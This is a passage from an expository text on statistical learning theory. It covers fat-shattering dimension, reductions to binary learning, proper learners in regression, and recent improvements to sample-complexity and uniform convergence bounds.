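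For non-decreasing functions on a line, the dimension is 1/γ, rounded down. If a function has to be high at one point and low at the next, it can't go down between them, so the second point's level must be at least γ above the first's. At most 1/γ such levels fit between 0 and 1. The dimension is 10 at γ = 0.1 and 100 at γ = 0.01.

#### A binary problem inside the class

Simon's *Bounds on the number of examples needed for learning functions* (1997) derives lower bounds by showing that every nontrivial function class contains a hard problem with only two values per point. For example, if the ith of ten points can have the value (i − 1)/10 or i/10, every combination of values is non-decreasing, so the class of non-decreasing functions contains a copy of all 1,024 labellings of ten points. No prediction can be less than 0.05 from both values at a point. If a learner's predictions are less than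 0.05 from the truth except with probability ε, rounding them to the nearer value therefore gives a binary learner with error at most ε. The binary lower bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε then applies, with d = 10.

Simon showed that for some natural classes of real-valued functions, including non-decreasing functions, the lower bounds from the hardest two-valued subproblem are within a logarithmic factor of the number of examples needed, even though learning the real-valued functions looks much harder than that subproblem.

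This reduction needs two exact values at each point, as in the Natarajan dimension. Fat-shattering isn't enough when there is no noise, because exact values can reveal which function produced them. If the later decimals of every function's values encode an index unique to that function, one example identifies it, however large the fat-shattering dimension is.

Proper learners can also need an extra log(1/ε) factor in regression without noise. Høgsgaard, Larsen and Zou (2026), in *The Interplay Between Interpolation and Aggregation in Regression*, measure error as the probability of being off by more than γ. Their dimension d_γ is the largest number of points on which functions in H can produce every combination of matching a fixed function and missing it by more than γ. On some classes a proper learner needs order (d_γ/ε) log(1/ε) examples. Taking the median of three functions, each fitted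 perfectly to a separate part of the sample, needs only order d_γ/ε, which is the best possible for a broad group of methods that combine fitted functions. Other learners can do far better on some classes, including one where d_γ is infinite and combining any finite number of functions by averages or medians fails almost everywhere. The known bound for these other learners still has logarithmic factors.

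#### With noisy labels

In the agnostic setting, the fat-shattering dimension determines whether a real-valued class is learnable. Measure a function's error by its average distance from the label. Suppose H fat-shatters arbitrarily large sets at scale γ, and an adversary fixes the label of each point in such a set as 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss. Any prediction at an unseen point is off by 1/2 on average. Fat-shattering gives each point a level such that, whatever the labels, some function in H is at least γ/2 above the level where the label is 1 and at least γ/2 below it where the label is 0. That function's average error is at most about 1/2 − γ/2. Since the set can be much larger than the sample, no amount of data guarantees an excess error below γ/2.

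*Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the dimension d at scale γ is finite, order d/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, give an excess error of γ/2 + ε. Philip Long's 2001 bound grew as 1/ε³.

A related question is how many examples it takes to estimate the averages of all functions in H at once. Here the unavoidable error is γ instead of γ/2. Researchers had long been able to get either the right error or the right number of examples, but not both:

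| Result | Largest error over all functions | Logarithms in sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Alon and co-authors, 1997 | cγ + ε, with c at least 10 | yes |
| Bartlett and Long, 1998 | cγ + ε, for any c above 2 | yes |
| Colomboni and colleagues, 2023 | cγ + ε, for some constant c | no |
| Aiyer and colleagues, May 2026 | γ + ε | yes |
| Alon and colleagues, October 2026 | γ + ε | no |

The constant c matters because, with c = 10 and γ = 0.1, the guarantee is trivial for functions with values between 0 and 1. Colomboni, Esposito and Paudice (2023), in *An Improved Uniform Convergence Bound with Fat-Shattering Dimension*, used chaining to remove a factor of log²(1/ε), which is about 21 at ε = 0.01. But ordinary chaining loses a constant factor in the scale. Its approximations can only get within about γ/2 of a function, so successive approximations may stay γ apart at every scale instead of getting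 closer.

Alon and colleagues solve this by moving each approximation towards the previous one. Suppose a function is within distance R of one approximation and within a slightly smaller distance r of the next. They can then move the second approximation to within √(R² − r²) of the first while keeping it within r of every function that both approximated. For R = 0.0501 and r = 0.05, the two approximations are then at most about 0.003 apart instead of 0.1.

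The approximations come from partial concepts. Each function defines a partial concept that labels a point 1 if the function is at least γ/2 above the current approximation, 0 if it is at least γ/2 below, and ⋆ otherwise. These partial concepts form a class of VC dimension at most d, and its completions give the direction in which to correct each value.

The resulting sample size is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε², and some classes require this many examples. Alon and colleagues build such a class by taking a binary class of dimension d and adding to each rule an arbitrary function of a second, independent input. The added function varies by just under γ, so it doesn't raise the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ. But it can take its lowest value on the whole sample and its highest everywhere else, which contributes an error of almost γ. The remaining ε must then come from estimating the binary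 rules, and the biased-coin argument applies again.

This theorem doesn't directly remove the remaining logarithmic factors for learning, because using it with ERM gives an excess error of γ + ε, while other learners can approach γ/2. Aiyer and colleagues left open whether the logarithmic factors in their bound at γ/2 are necessary.
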